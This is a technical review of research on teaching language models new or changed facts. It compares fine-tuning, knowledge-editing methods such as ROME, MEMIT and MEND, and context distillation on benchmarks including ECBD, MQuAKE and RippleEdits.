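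Onoe and colleagues could not give ROME a meaningful score on ECBD. ROME needs a subject, a relation and an object, and many definitions don't divide up that way. They used a span of each definition as the object and the words before it as the prompt. This worked reasonably well for *Tale of the Nine Tailed*, a South Korean television drama, where the object was "drama". For the 2020 UEFA Super Cup, the subject was "UEFA" and the object was "was the", so the edit contained almost nothing about the match. ROME's code also couldn't process some names next to brackets or asterisks. With this format, perplexity went above 100 on both ECBD sets. The researchers left these scores out of their main results because ROME was not designed for general definitions.

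ROME may work poorly on new entities even when the format fits. The researchers used it to teach the model that Steve Jobs runs a company called "State Powers", and the model then generated text about his ideas in the field of energy. After an edit that put an unknown man, Lawrence Palmer, in charge of Apple, the model generated text describing him as the designer of Macintosh computers. But when the edit put Palmer in charge of State Powers, the generated text described him as famous for a role in a television series. Three samples of text are weak evidence, but they fit the key-value account of ROME. An edit attaches a value to a key, and if the model has learned nothing about either the subject or the object, its later layers have little information to use.

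These problems don't rule out all targeted editing of definitions. In a later test on entities from 2022, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave MEMIT a longer part of the definition as the object, and editing one entity at a time lowered perplexity slightly.

### Would more training have helped?

Fine-tuning might have done badly on ECBD because the training was too light. Onoe and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 0.000003 for ECBD and 0.0005 for Entity Inferences. They made five passes over each definition in ECBD and ten over each definition in Entity Inferences. These settings could explain some of the difference in results between the two test sets, and why fine-tuning damaged other answers much more on Entity Inferences.

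But stronger training did not solve the problem on ECBD. Using 200 ECBD probes, the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold and tracked GPT-Neo over up to eight passes. As training went on, perplexity got worse both on unrelated entities and on the probes about the new entity. Padmanabhan and colleagues later found that GPT-Neo's perplexity on the definition sentence dropped steeply within 5 to 10 updates. The model learned the sentence quickly, but further updates did not keep improving its predictions about the entity.

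Onoe and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo directly on the probe sentences with the answers filled in, a condition they call "train-on-test". This is no use as a teaching method because it gives the model the answers, but it provides a rough upper bound for fine-tuning. MEND and fine-tuning on the definition both came reasonably close to the bound on ECBD-Easy but fell far short of it on ECBD. On Entity Inferences, fine-tuning on the definition could match putting the definition in the prompt, but was still well below the bound.

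The train-on-test result shows that a few gradient steps can make the missing words likely, but not that a model could infer them from the definition. The prompt condition is better evidence for that, because the prompt contains only the definition and the probe, and GPT-Neo's perplexity still falls to 22.5. The researchers concluded that the problem probably lies in how training uses the definition, not in what the definition contains. This supports the writing explanation, at least for the part of the gap that the prompt closes. It does not show what weights would let the model use the definition without having it in the prompt.

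### Copying a word or using a fact

The researchers then asked whether the gains came mostly from probes whose answers were in the definition. They compared 92 such probes in Entity Inferences and 152 in ECBD-Easy with the remaining probes in Entity Inferences and ECBD. They tracked the correct answer's rank among the options on Entity Inferences and the percentage change in perplexity on ECBD.

Fine-tuning improved GPT-Neo's predictions on average in both collections when the definition contained the answer. Otherwise, predictions on most ECBD probes hardly changed, although the results on Entity Inferences were a little better. The Dixie Fire is an example where the definition lacks the answer. It describes an active wildfire in several Californian counties, and the model must predict what the smoke caused across the western United States. The answer, "unhealthy air quality", is a natural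 effect of a large wildfire, but none of those words are in the definition. Fine-tuning on the definition makes "wildfire" and "California" more likely after the fire's name, but to get the probe right, the model also has to apply what it has learned about wildfires in general.

Liu and colleagues later found the same pattern with verbatim and non-verbatim questions about changed facts. On ECBD, having the answer in the definition mattered even more when the definition was in the prompt than after fine-tuning. A model with "Arizona" in its prompt can copy it, which helps to explain the perplexity of 3.2 on ECBD-Easy. The in-context baseline therefore measures everything a model can do with a text, including copying, so a method's share of the in-context gain is not a pure measure of inference.

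An answer can also be close to the definition without appearing in it, so Onoe and colleagues measured the similarity between each probe sentence and its definition. One of their measures was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The *Dracula* probe and definition share only the name, 1 word out of 14, so their similarity is about 0.07. On Entity Inferences, fine-tuning helped more when the two sentences were more similar. On ECBD, similarity and improvement were almost unrelated. The researchers took this as a sign that ECBD requires a different and harder kind of inference. Alternatively, word overlap between whole sentences may be too crude a measure, since two sentences can share a name and several common words without the definition helping to fill the gap.

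### Larger models and longer lessons

The 2023 study has several limits. Its models date from 2019 to 2021 and are tiny by current standards, each result comes from a single run, and each lesson is one English sentence. The study also covers only new entities, so it doesn't show what happens when a lesson contradicts something the model has already learned. Later experiments used larger models and different lessons.

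The closest repeat is by Padmanabhan and colleagues, who used ECBD entities from 2022. GPT-Neo did somewhat better than before. Fine-tuning lowered its perplexity from 31.0 to 28.5, which is 27% of the improvement from the prompt, which lowered it to 21.9. LLaMA-2, with 7 billion weights, is about five times the size of GPT-Neo but was no better at learning from a single sentence. Fine-tuning on the definition raised its perplexity from 8.6 to 9.0, while the prompt lowered it to 7.2. Context distillation did better than fine-tuning on both models. The researchers describe only the two smaller models in their study as having minimal knowledge of the entities, so LLaMA-2 may have seen some of them before, which would leave it less to learn from a definition.

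Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using invented people and companies, which can't have appeared in a model's earlier training data. Unlike ECBD, their test also checks whether the model can recall the second fact each inference needs, such as which currency the United States uses. The small Qwen model in their main test answered 91.2% of these single-fact questions correctly before training on the texts about the new entities and 88.2% afterwards, so missing background knowledge can't explain its 12.0% accuracy on the combined questions. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights showed a similar pattern.

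Park and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, all in the Qwen2.5 family. They wrote 75 short news items, each with five multiple-choice questions about its consequences. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with at least 3 billion weights did well when the item was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on the item itself. The gap remained even in the largest model, so small size can't fully explain the 2023 result. Training the models on questions and answers they had written about the news narrowed the gap considerably.

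The strongest recent results also come from training on questions. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model about natural disasters from 2025, after its training data ended. The material was Wikipedia articles totaling about 200,000 tokens, far more than a single definition of each disaster. They asked the model direct questions about the disasters and indirect ones that did not name them, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

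| Condition | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers about the articles | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Continued pretraining achieved only 7% of the in-context gain on indirect questions, much like the ECBD result. But the model also got only 37% of direct questions right, even when Shenfeld and colleagues accepted incomplete answers that contained no errors. It may have failed mainly because it couldn't recall the facts, so the 7% is weak evidence about whether it could have reasoned with them.

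The researchers interpret the 80% result for fine-tuning on questions as a sign that it teaches specific answers without integrating the facts. Their figures don't clearly support this, because the model did equally well on direct and indirect questions. The training questions could also have covered much of what the indirect questions ask, as the question set was about five times as long as the articles. An article on an earthquake may well mention humanitarian aid, so the model would only have to recall that fact without being given the disaster's name. This is harder than repeating a sentence, but it isn't the same as predicting unhealthy air from a definition that mentions only a wildfire.

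## Does distilling from a model that can see the definition work better?

Onoe and colleagues found that a definition helped a model far more in the prompt than as training text. Context distillation is meant to move that benefit into the weights. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher with the definition in its prompt and a student without it, and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. On realistic sentences about new entities, distillation produced 57% to 69% of the gain from putting the definition in the prompt, at least twice as much as fine-tuning on the definition did.

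### The algorithm

Padmanabhan and colleagues teach a model about one entity in four steps.

1. A generator model receives the definition and writes five continuations of it, each up to 40 tokens long. The generator is either GPT-3.5, a much stronger model from OpenAI, or the same model that will be the student. If a continuation doesn't name the entity, the researchers put the name in front.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, processes the definition followed by a continuation. This gives a probability for every possible next token at each position.
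3. The student processes the continuation alone.
4. Training shifts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position after the entity's name. The researchers make five passes over each continuation.

In the paper's illustration, the definition is "ChatGPT is an AI chatbot by OpenAI" and the continuation is "ChatGPT can respond to natural language questions". A model trained before ChatGPT existed is unlikely to predict "respond" after "ChatGPT can". It gives the word a higher probability when the definition is in its prompt, and the student learns to do the same without the definition.

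For a definition d and a continuation c of n tokens, with the entity's name ending at position ℓ, the loss is

L = (1 / (n − ℓ)) Σⱼ KL(p_teacher(· | d, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁))

where j runs from ℓ + 1 to n. The loss skips the earlier tokens because nothing there tells the student which entity the text is about. Training on them could change the model's predictions about any subject.

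The KL divergence of teacher probabilities t from student probabilities s is

KL(t ‖ s) = Σ t(w) ln(t(w) / s(w))

summed over every possible next token w. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the student gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then

KL = 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.9) = 1.075 − 0.324 ≈ 0.75 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the student also gives 0.6 and 0.4. Fine-tuning instead pushes the probability of the token that appears in the text towards 1, regardless of how likely the definition makes that token.

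### Which tokens carry the lesson

One of the entities is the Padma Bridge, which the definition describes as a road and rail bridge across a river in Bangladesh. A continuation calls it "a critical asset for connecting Dhaka and the western region". Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, isn't in the definition, but a model that has learned some geography can guess it from the country's name.

Padmanabhan and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood of each token in the continuations (−ln of the probability GPT-Neo gives it). Adding the definition to the prompt lowered this value from 6.77 to 4.19 for "Dh", the first token of "Dhaka", so the token's probability rose roughly thirteenfold, from about 0.11% to 1.5%. The value hardly changed for "asset", since the definition gives little reason to expect that word.

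Distillation therefore makes almost no update for "asset", while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentence would train the model to produce it. At "Dh", distillation teaches the model to expect Bangladeshi places somewhat more after the bridge's name, which is an inference from the definition. (The figures for "Dh" concern a single token, while the KL divergence at that position depends on all the possible tokens.)

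Not everything the student learns is inference, however. The tokens that became much more likely with the definition in the prompt were mostly words copied from it. Although the student never trained directly on the definition, distillation also made it more likely, probably because the continuations share many words with it.

### Results on new entities

The main test again measured perplexity on the missing words in ECBD.

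| Condition | GPT-Neo | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 31.0 | 32.9 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 30.0 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 28.9 | 30.6 | 8.9 |
| MEND | 35.2 | not tested | not tested |
| MEMIT | not tested | 32.6 | not tested |
| Distillation, student's own continuations | 26.0 | 27.6 | 8.0 |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 25.3 | 26.8 | 7.8 |
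| Definition in the prompt | 21.9 | 24.0 | 7.2 |

When GPT-3.5 wrote the continuations, distillation achieved 63% of the gain from putting the definition in context on GPT-Neo, 69% on GPT-2 XL and 57% on LLaMA-2. Fine-tuning on the definition achieved 27% on GPT-Neo and 33% on GPT-2 XL, and MEND made GPT-Neo clearly worse.

These perplexities are not comparable with the ECBD figures from Onoe and colleagues' 2023 study, which used an earlier subset of entities. Padmanabhan and colleagues chose entities from 2022 so that GPT-3.5 would have no information about them beyond the definition. Otherwise, it could have added other facts about them to the continuations it generated. Using the student's own continuations avoids this problem and gives only slightly worse results.

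On Entity Inferences, the easier multiple-choice set, distillation's main advantage was that it did less damage to accuracy on probes about other entities. After distilling from its own continuations, GPT-Neo scored 32.6% on those probes, compared with 18.3% after fine-tuning on the definition. Its score on Entity Inferences itself was 61.8%, compared with 57.7%. GPT-2 XL scored lower after distilling from its own continuations (58.2%) than after fine-tuning (62.9%). With GPT-3.5's continuations, both models scored higher than they did with the definition in the prompt. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 may have added information beyond the definition, so these scores are weaker evidence of inference from it.

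### Is it the extra text or the teacher's probabilities?

Distillation gives the model more text to learn from than a single definition sentence, so the continuations themselves might explain the gain. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned models on the definition and then on GPT-3.5's continuations. On ECBD, GPT-Neo scored 28.9 (lower is better), slightly worse than after training on the definition alone and much worse than the 25.3 from distillation.

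This control is flawed because the model had the definition in its prompt while training on the continuations. It could predict words such as "Dhaka" from the prompt, so there was less need to store anything in its weights. A fairer control would have left the definition out, as distillation does for the student. The control did slightly better than distillation on Entity Inferences with GPT-Neo (66.5% against 65.9%), though it did more damage to answers about other entities.

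Clearer evidence comes from an experiment that replaced either the definition or the continuations with material about other entities. It again used GPT-Neo and ECBD.

| Definition given to the teacher | Continuations | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another entity's | Correct | 33.6 | +2.6 |
| Correct | Other entities' | 28.9 | −2.1 |
| Correct | Other entities', with the correct name in front | 26.7 | −4.3 |
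| Correct | Correct | 25.3 | −5.7 |

With the wrong definition, the right continuations made the model worse. With the right definition, unrelated continuations still gave three quarters of the full improvement, as long as each began with the new entity's name. Most of the gain must therefore come from the teacher's probabilities, because those continuations contained nothing about the entity except its name. (The researchers say that unrelated continuations without the name also did better than fine-tuning, but their own table gives 28.5 for fine-tuning on the definition, which is slightly better than 28.9.)

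The gain might also come from the student learning the style of Wikipedia sentences. Distillation lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity on 40 well-known entities from 26.1 to 25.6. That is a drop of about 2%, compared with 18% on the new entities, so style can explain only a small part of the gain.

Varied continuations also help. Using one continuation ten times gave a perplexity of 25.3, and using ten different ones once each gave 23.5. Most of the benefit came from the first two, and using more than five added little.

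### Many entities and false statements

Padmanabhan and colleagues taught between 10 and 150 entities at once by training on a shuffled set of continuations for all of them. Distillation continued to work reasonably well up to 150 entities, while MEMIT raised perplexity once there were more than 25. Distillation harmed GPT-Neo's predictions about other entities but not GPT-2 XL's. The test set was too small to try thousands of entities.

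Distillation worked less well on CounterFact, whose statements are deliberately false. The researchers taught GPT-2 XL a sample of 150 statements and tested it on the original wording (efficacy), different wording (paraphrase) and neighbouring subjects.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 19.3% | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 92.0% | 10.5% |
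| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.3% | 42.7% | 40.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 95.3% | 13.8% |
| Distillation | 79.3% | 68.0% | 22.8% |

ROME and ordinary fine-tuning beat distillation on efficacy and paraphrase. One likely reason is that they raise the probability of the false answer as high as they can, while distillation only trains the student to match the probability the teacher gives it. If the teacher's prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but the teacher still gives Paris some probability, the student learns to do the same. Distillation did less damage to neighbouring subjects than ROME or ordinary fine-tuning, but the damage was still severe. None of these scores measures inference, so the table doesn't show which method would best make a changed fact propagate.

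### Letting the student write the training text

In the 2023 method, the student trains on text that a model wrote while it could see the definition, which researchers call off-policy training. In on-policy training, the student writes its own answer to a question without the document, and the teacher, which has the document, supplies probabilities for each next token in that answer. The aim is to train the student in the situations it will meet, including those that follow its own mistakes.

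In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to lessons drawn from past solution attempts and to system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. The method improved performance on mathematics, text-based games and other tasks. They did not test whether models could recall new facts or draw inferences from them.

In the study of 2025 natural disasters, Shenfeld and colleagues used on-policy distillation to teach a model new facts. The teacher's prompt contained both the relevant article and a worked answer to the question. The student trained this way answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct. The figure was 75% when the teacher had only the article, and results were worse still when it had only the answer. This comparison measures recall, and only the study's indirect questions come closer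 to testing inference.

The worked answer helps because an article alone does not indicate which details a good answer needs. The 89% therefore depends on having question-and-answer pairs to train on, which a bare definition does not provide. The method also takes about four times as long as fine-tuning on the same pairs. Students sometimes copied irrelevant patterns from the teacher, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss reduced this.

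The study gives no direct evidence that on-policy training teaches facts better than off-policy distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues did find that on-policy training worked better when both methods used the same teacher, but the task was choosing the right software tool for a request.

### Facts the student cannot guess

On-policy training can be the weaker choice for teaching new facts. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) built a test in which guessing was useless. They gave the teacher a document listing 64 keys, each with a random code, and trained the student to answer questions such as "What is the code for this key?" without the document. They varied the length of the codes, the size of their alphabet, which model wrote the training text, and which direction of KL divergence the loss used.

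The 2023 method uses forward KL, KL(t ‖ s), which averages over the teacher's probabilities. On-policy methods usually use reverse KL, KL(s ‖ t), which averages over the student's. The difference is important when the student gives the right token almost no chance. The model turns a raw score for each token into a probability, and the gradient determines how strongly training pushes that score. For a token w, the gradients are

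forward: s(w) − t(w)

reverse: s(w) [ln(s(w) / t(w)) − KL(s ‖ t)]

In the two-token example, suppose the student gives the first token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, while the teacher still gives it 0.6. The forward gradient then has a size of about 0.6 and the reverse gradient about 0.007, over 80 times smaller. Reverse KL therefore does little to raise the probability of the tokens that the student most needs to learn.

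The second problem is that the student trains on text it wrote itself. If the code is ABCD and the student starts with X, the rest of that answer only trains it on what should follow X. It gets no practice at continuing from A, AB or ABC until it has learned to start correctly. Training on the teacher's text gives it practice at all of those positions from the start of training.

Both problems appeared in the results. On short codes made of digits, students trained with forward KL learned nearly everything within 100 steps, while those trained with reverse KL were still improving at step 400. On-policy training collapsed, even with forward KL, when the codes were 64 tokens long instead of 23, although the two sets were about equally hard to guess. Off-policy training with forward KL still performed well on the longer codes.

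Cho and colleagues then tested real documents, using 20 scientific papers from each of two collections. For each paper, they trained a separate copy of each model on questions about it. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. Mean reciprocal rank gives a question 1 point if the model's first answer is right, half a point if its second is, and so on.

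| Condition | QASPER, F1 | BioASQ, mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.148 | 0.151 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 0.390 | 0.324 |
| Off-policy distillation, forward KL | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Adaptive-policy distillation | 0.558 | 0.486 |
| Document in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.748 |

On BioASQ, on-policy distillation achieved 29% of the in-context gain and off-policy distillation achieved 42%. Fine-tuning on answers the teacher had written achieved 49%, so the teacher's full probabilities were not an advantage here. With Qwen3 8B, however, off-policy distillation beat fine-tuning on both collections. All of these scores measure recall of a document's content, not the ability to draw inferences from it.

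Switching from reverse to forward KL was enough to fix most of the on-policy deficit. On BioASQ, it raised the Llama score from 0.324 to 0.450, while switching to the teacher's text but keeping reverse KL left it at 0.310. The paper's method, adaptive-policy distillation, relies more on the teacher's text and forward KL where the two models disagree most. A version that strongly corrected only 3.8% of tokens before training, and fewer afterwards, still reached 0.469. As with "Dhaka" in the Padma Bridge text, a small number of tokens seem to account for most of what the model learns.

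This also helps explain why Shenfeld and colleagues succeeded. They present their method with reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice. Their teacher also had a worked answer, and their students may have been able to guess more about a hurricane or an earthquake than about a random code.

Other recent studies support the account, though most of them also test only recall. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, taught invented facts such as the name of someone's coach, with answers between 4 and 32 tokens long. Off-policy distillation learned all lengths quickly, while on-policy distillation learned the short answers first and was still behind on the longest at the end of training. In *MIXSD* (2026), where the answers were names of invented entities, on-policy distillation reached at least 99% recall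 on all three Qwen3 models. That fits the other results if short answers are easier for on-policy distillation to learn. On-policy distillation also damaged the models' general abilities. It lowered Qwen3 8B's average score on five unrelated benchmarks from 72.2% to 61.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 46.1%.

The teacher can also hold the new facts in its weights, with no document in its prompt. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this with random tables that convert pairs of digits into other digits. The student had learned some tables and could already apply them in a chain, writing out each step. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL from a teacher that had learned five more tables, the student averaged 13.12% on single questions about those five and 0.54% on seven-step chains. The chains require the student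 to use new facts together, but at 13% accuracy per step they would almost always fail, so the 0.54% reflects poor recall and is weak evidence about inference.

Switching to forward KL raised recall on single questions from 10.95% to 54.10% on Qwen3 4B, and from 32.95% to 94.10% on Gemma 2 2B. Reverse KL, however, was good at teaching students a new, branching way to combine tables they had already learned. The students averaged 79.10% on arrangements that neither they nor the teacher had trained on. On-policy distillation can evidently teach a way of combining facts even when it fails to teach the facts.

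Off-policy distillation is still used to teach facts. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses a version of the 2023 method as its fixed training procedure. The agents prepare questions and answers to teach later events to Talkie, a model originally trained only on text from before 1931. The benchmark scores Talkie on multiple-choice questions about the facts, so it too measures recall.

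### A direct test of inference

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* gives the most direct evidence on inference. The researchers taught facts to Qwen3 32B, which is much larger than the models in the 2023 study. The teacher had a short background story about each new fact in its prompt, and the student usually did not. Training was off-policy and used forward KL.

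The study includes three students that are useful to compare. One was fine-tuned on answers to direct questions about the new facts. The other two learned from the teacher's probabilities, one on direct questions and the other on multi-hop questions. The scores below are for test questions that require a new fact as a step, answered without written reasoning. FictBio contains realistic changes, such as a company appointing an invented person as its chief executive. MQuAKE-CF and ReCoE contain counterfactual changes.

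| Method | FictBio, original questions | FictBio, two or three new facts | MQuAKE-CF | ReCoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 15.6% | 17.6% | 41.8% |
| Fine-tuning, direct questions | 86.5% | 36.5% | 23.7% | 28.8% |
| Distillation, direct questions | 88.7% | 62.5% | 36.0% | 65.5% |
| Distillation, multi-hop questions | 93.8% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 78.9% |

With direct questions, distillation was only slightly better than fine-tuning on the original FictBio questions. The answer to some of those questions may be the new person's name, which a model can give by repeating a word from its training. Distillation's lead was much larger on questions that needed two or three new facts, and on ReCoE, which includes tasks such as counting and comparing. Recall can't explain the difference between the methods, because both scored at least 98% on rephrased direct questions in FictBio.

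The distilled student's lead over the fine-tuned model grew when both could write out their reasoning. On FictBio questions needing several new facts, the distilled student rose from 62.5% to 84.4%, while the fine-tuned model rose only from 36.5% to 37.5%. The fine-tuned model could state the facts it had been taught when asked directly, but it often failed to use them in its chain of thought.

Training on multi-hop questions helped most, especially on MQuAKE-CF. But those questions trained the student models to use the new facts as steps towards other answers, so their scores reflect the choice of training questions as well as distillation.

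Students recalled the new facts and reasoned with them less well when the researchers replaced the background stories in the teacher's prompt with bare statements of the facts. The teacher's written reasoning suggests why. It sometimes described a new fact as something the user wanted the teacher to accept despite a conflict with real-world knowledge, and students trained on that reasoning learned to treat the fact as an assumption for the question at hand.

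## What happens when a fact the model already holds is changed?

A model that has learned a fact has usually learned some of its consequences too, so changing the fact should also change other answers. MQuAKE and RippleEdits, two benchmarks from 2023, test whether it does. On both, edited models could usually state the changed fact but often failed to use it to answer other questions. Liu and colleagues later compared fine-tuning and editing on the same questions. When the answer was not a word from the taught text, continued pretraining and MEMIT each produced at most a third of the gain from putting the fact in the prompt. PropMEND, which trains a helper network on such questions, matched the gain from prompting but did much worse when both the entities and the relations were new to it.

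### How MQuAKE builds its questions

Zhong and colleagues join triples from Wikidata into chains of two, three or four, in which the object of each triple is the subject of the next. They use 37 common relations and only the entities that Wikipedia articles link to most. They ask GPT-J about each fact in a chain on its own, and discard the chain if the model gets any wrong. Missing background knowledge therefore can't explain a wrong answer to the combined question.

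One chain runs from the film character WALL-E to his creator, Andrew Stanton, then to Stanton's employer, Pixar, and then to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. The question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" The researchers then replace the object of at least one fact with a random one that fits the relation. In this example, they make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing, and to work this out, the model has to combine both new facts with the old fact that Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow.

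ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly, so the scores are somewhat generous. The main set, MQuAKE-CF, contains false changes like these. A smaller set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 chains with one real change each, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister.

### Results on GPT-J

Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-J on 3,000 chains from MQuAKE-CF, editing the facts for one chain at a time. The top row shows scores for the original facts, and the other rows show scores for the changed ones.

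| Method | Edits recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions, answered directly | Multi-hop questions, with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After fine-tuning, the model recalled fewer than half of the edits, probably because the researchers trained a single layer and tightly limited how far its weights could move. After MEMIT's edits, the model recalled every fact in 91.3% of chains, so poor recall can't explain its low multi-hop accuracy. Even if all its correct multi-hop answers came from those chains, it answered correctly on only about 8% of them.

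Even before editing, the model answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly, though it could recall every fact in every chain. It therefore has some of the same trouble combining facts from ordinary training, as the storage explanation predicts. The further drop to about 7% after editing fits the writing explanation.

But the size of that drop may be misleading, because the unedited model could have guessed some answers or learned them directly. With chain-of-thought, it scored 52.4% on four-hop questions but only 39.5% on two-hop questions, which would be odd if it worked through every link. The researchers' rules allow a country as an object only in the last two hops, and their examples of four-hop questions ask for a continent, a language or a capital, which are easy to guess. Random changes to the facts probably make guessing harder.

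### What chain-of-thought changes

Writing out the steps raised the score after ROME's edits from 7.4% to 19.9% but didn't help the unedited model, so the gain can't come from GPT-J generally answering better when it writes out the steps. More likely, the edited model can state the new fact when it reaches that step, which puts the bridge entity in its text.

The gain was largest on two-hop questions. With chain-of-thought, the ROME-edited model scored 37.3% on them, close to the unedited model's 39.5%. Zhong and colleagues don't give a separate two-hop score for direct answers, but it can't have been above about 20%, even if every correct direct answer was to a two-hop question. On short chains, then, the edit often stored the fact in a form that the model could recall and reason with in writing, but not use silently. (He and colleagues' results, described earlier, show that it also matters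 which hop the edit changes.)

The ROME-edited model still had difficulty with longer chains, scoring 10.0% on three-hop and 7.7% on four-hop questions, compared with 31.1% and 52.4% for the unedited model. Longer chains can contain more edited facts, and a mistake on any of them can make the final answer wrong. The score was 23.7% for chains with one edit and 5.0% for chains with four.

The contrast was even sharper on MQuAKE-T, which tests real changes to facts. ROME and MEMIT both recalled the edited facts perfectly but scored 0.3% on multi-hop questions answered directly. MEND scored 16.0%, or 38.2% with chain-of-thought, fairly close to the unedited model's 46.8%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may be especially good at editing certain relations, such as a country's head of state. MQuAKE-T covers only six relations, and MEND scored 11.7% with chain-of-thought on MQuAKE-CF, so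 MEND's success may not carry over to other kinds of fact.

### Keeping the changed fact as text

GPT-J can reason with changed facts when it sees them as text. Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, stores each changed fact as a sentence and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each, looks up the most similar stored sentence, and revises its answer if the sentence contradicts it. GPT-J scored 38.9% when only one chain's changes were stored, about the same as the unedited model on the original facts. With the changes for all 3,000 chains stored, the score fell to 14.2%, as the right sentence became harder to find.

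Editing the weights may still help when the changed facts are also supplied as text. On MQuAKE, *TASK Memory* (2026) reports multi-hop accuracy of 69.0% with the text alone and 76.8% with both the text and a weight edit. The full method, which also adjusts the model's internal vectors, reduced the share of answers that reverted to the old fact from 6.5% to 3.0%.

Zhong and colleagues also edited the facts for many chains into the weights together. MEMIT's score with chain-of-thought fell from 11.8% for one chain at a time to 5.4% for 3,000. In this kind of experiment, a change made for one chain could alter the correct answer for another, and *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that such conflicts made 998 of the 3,000 answers in the original test set wrong. Zhong and colleagues fixed the set in September 2024, and the scores above are from the corrected version.

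### The six query types in RippleEdits

MQuAKE tests only chains of facts. RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, covers more of the consequences of an edit and checks nearby facts that should stay the same. In its main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, who was a member of parliament.

| Query type | Example question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
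| Logical generalisation | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Prince, because siblinghood works both ways |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Member of parliament |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Nicholas Carminowe |
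| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling besides Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw, as before |

Compositionality I has the same form as the question about the currency of Adam Jacobson's native country. The new fact is the first step, and the answer is a fact the model already held about the new object. Compositionality II resembles the question about the founder of Harlow Tools, where the answer is the taught word itself.

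Half of the edits are real facts that had recently entered Wikidata. The other half are false, some of them about popular entities. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that the model could repeat afterwards, and only test questions whose underlying facts it could state beforehand. Otherwise, a failed edit or a missing fact could be mistaken for a failure to propagate the edit.

### Editing against the in-context baseline

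GPT-2 XL's average scores across the three groups of edits were low on four of the query types.

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

The model scores especially poorly on relation specificity. It had answered these questions correctly before the edit, and the correct answers had not changed, but it got more than 60% of them wrong afterwards. Editing the fact about Prince's siblings could easily make the model answer wrongly about his mother. Tests that use unrelated subjects would miss these errors.

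Subject aliasing was much easier, with scores of at least 86.8% in every test. The answer to both aliasing and compositionality II questions is the new object, but aliasing questions use another name for the subject, while compositionality II questions describe it, as in "the founder of Paisley Park Records". The difference in scores fits the key-value account of ROME and MEMIT.

Cohen and colleagues' in-context baseline put the change in the prompt, starting with "Imagine that". Averaged over all query types and edits, it beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion weights) and by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights). But GPT-3 with this baseline scored only 31.0% on logical generalisation for edits to popular entities, and it often declined to answer questions of that type.

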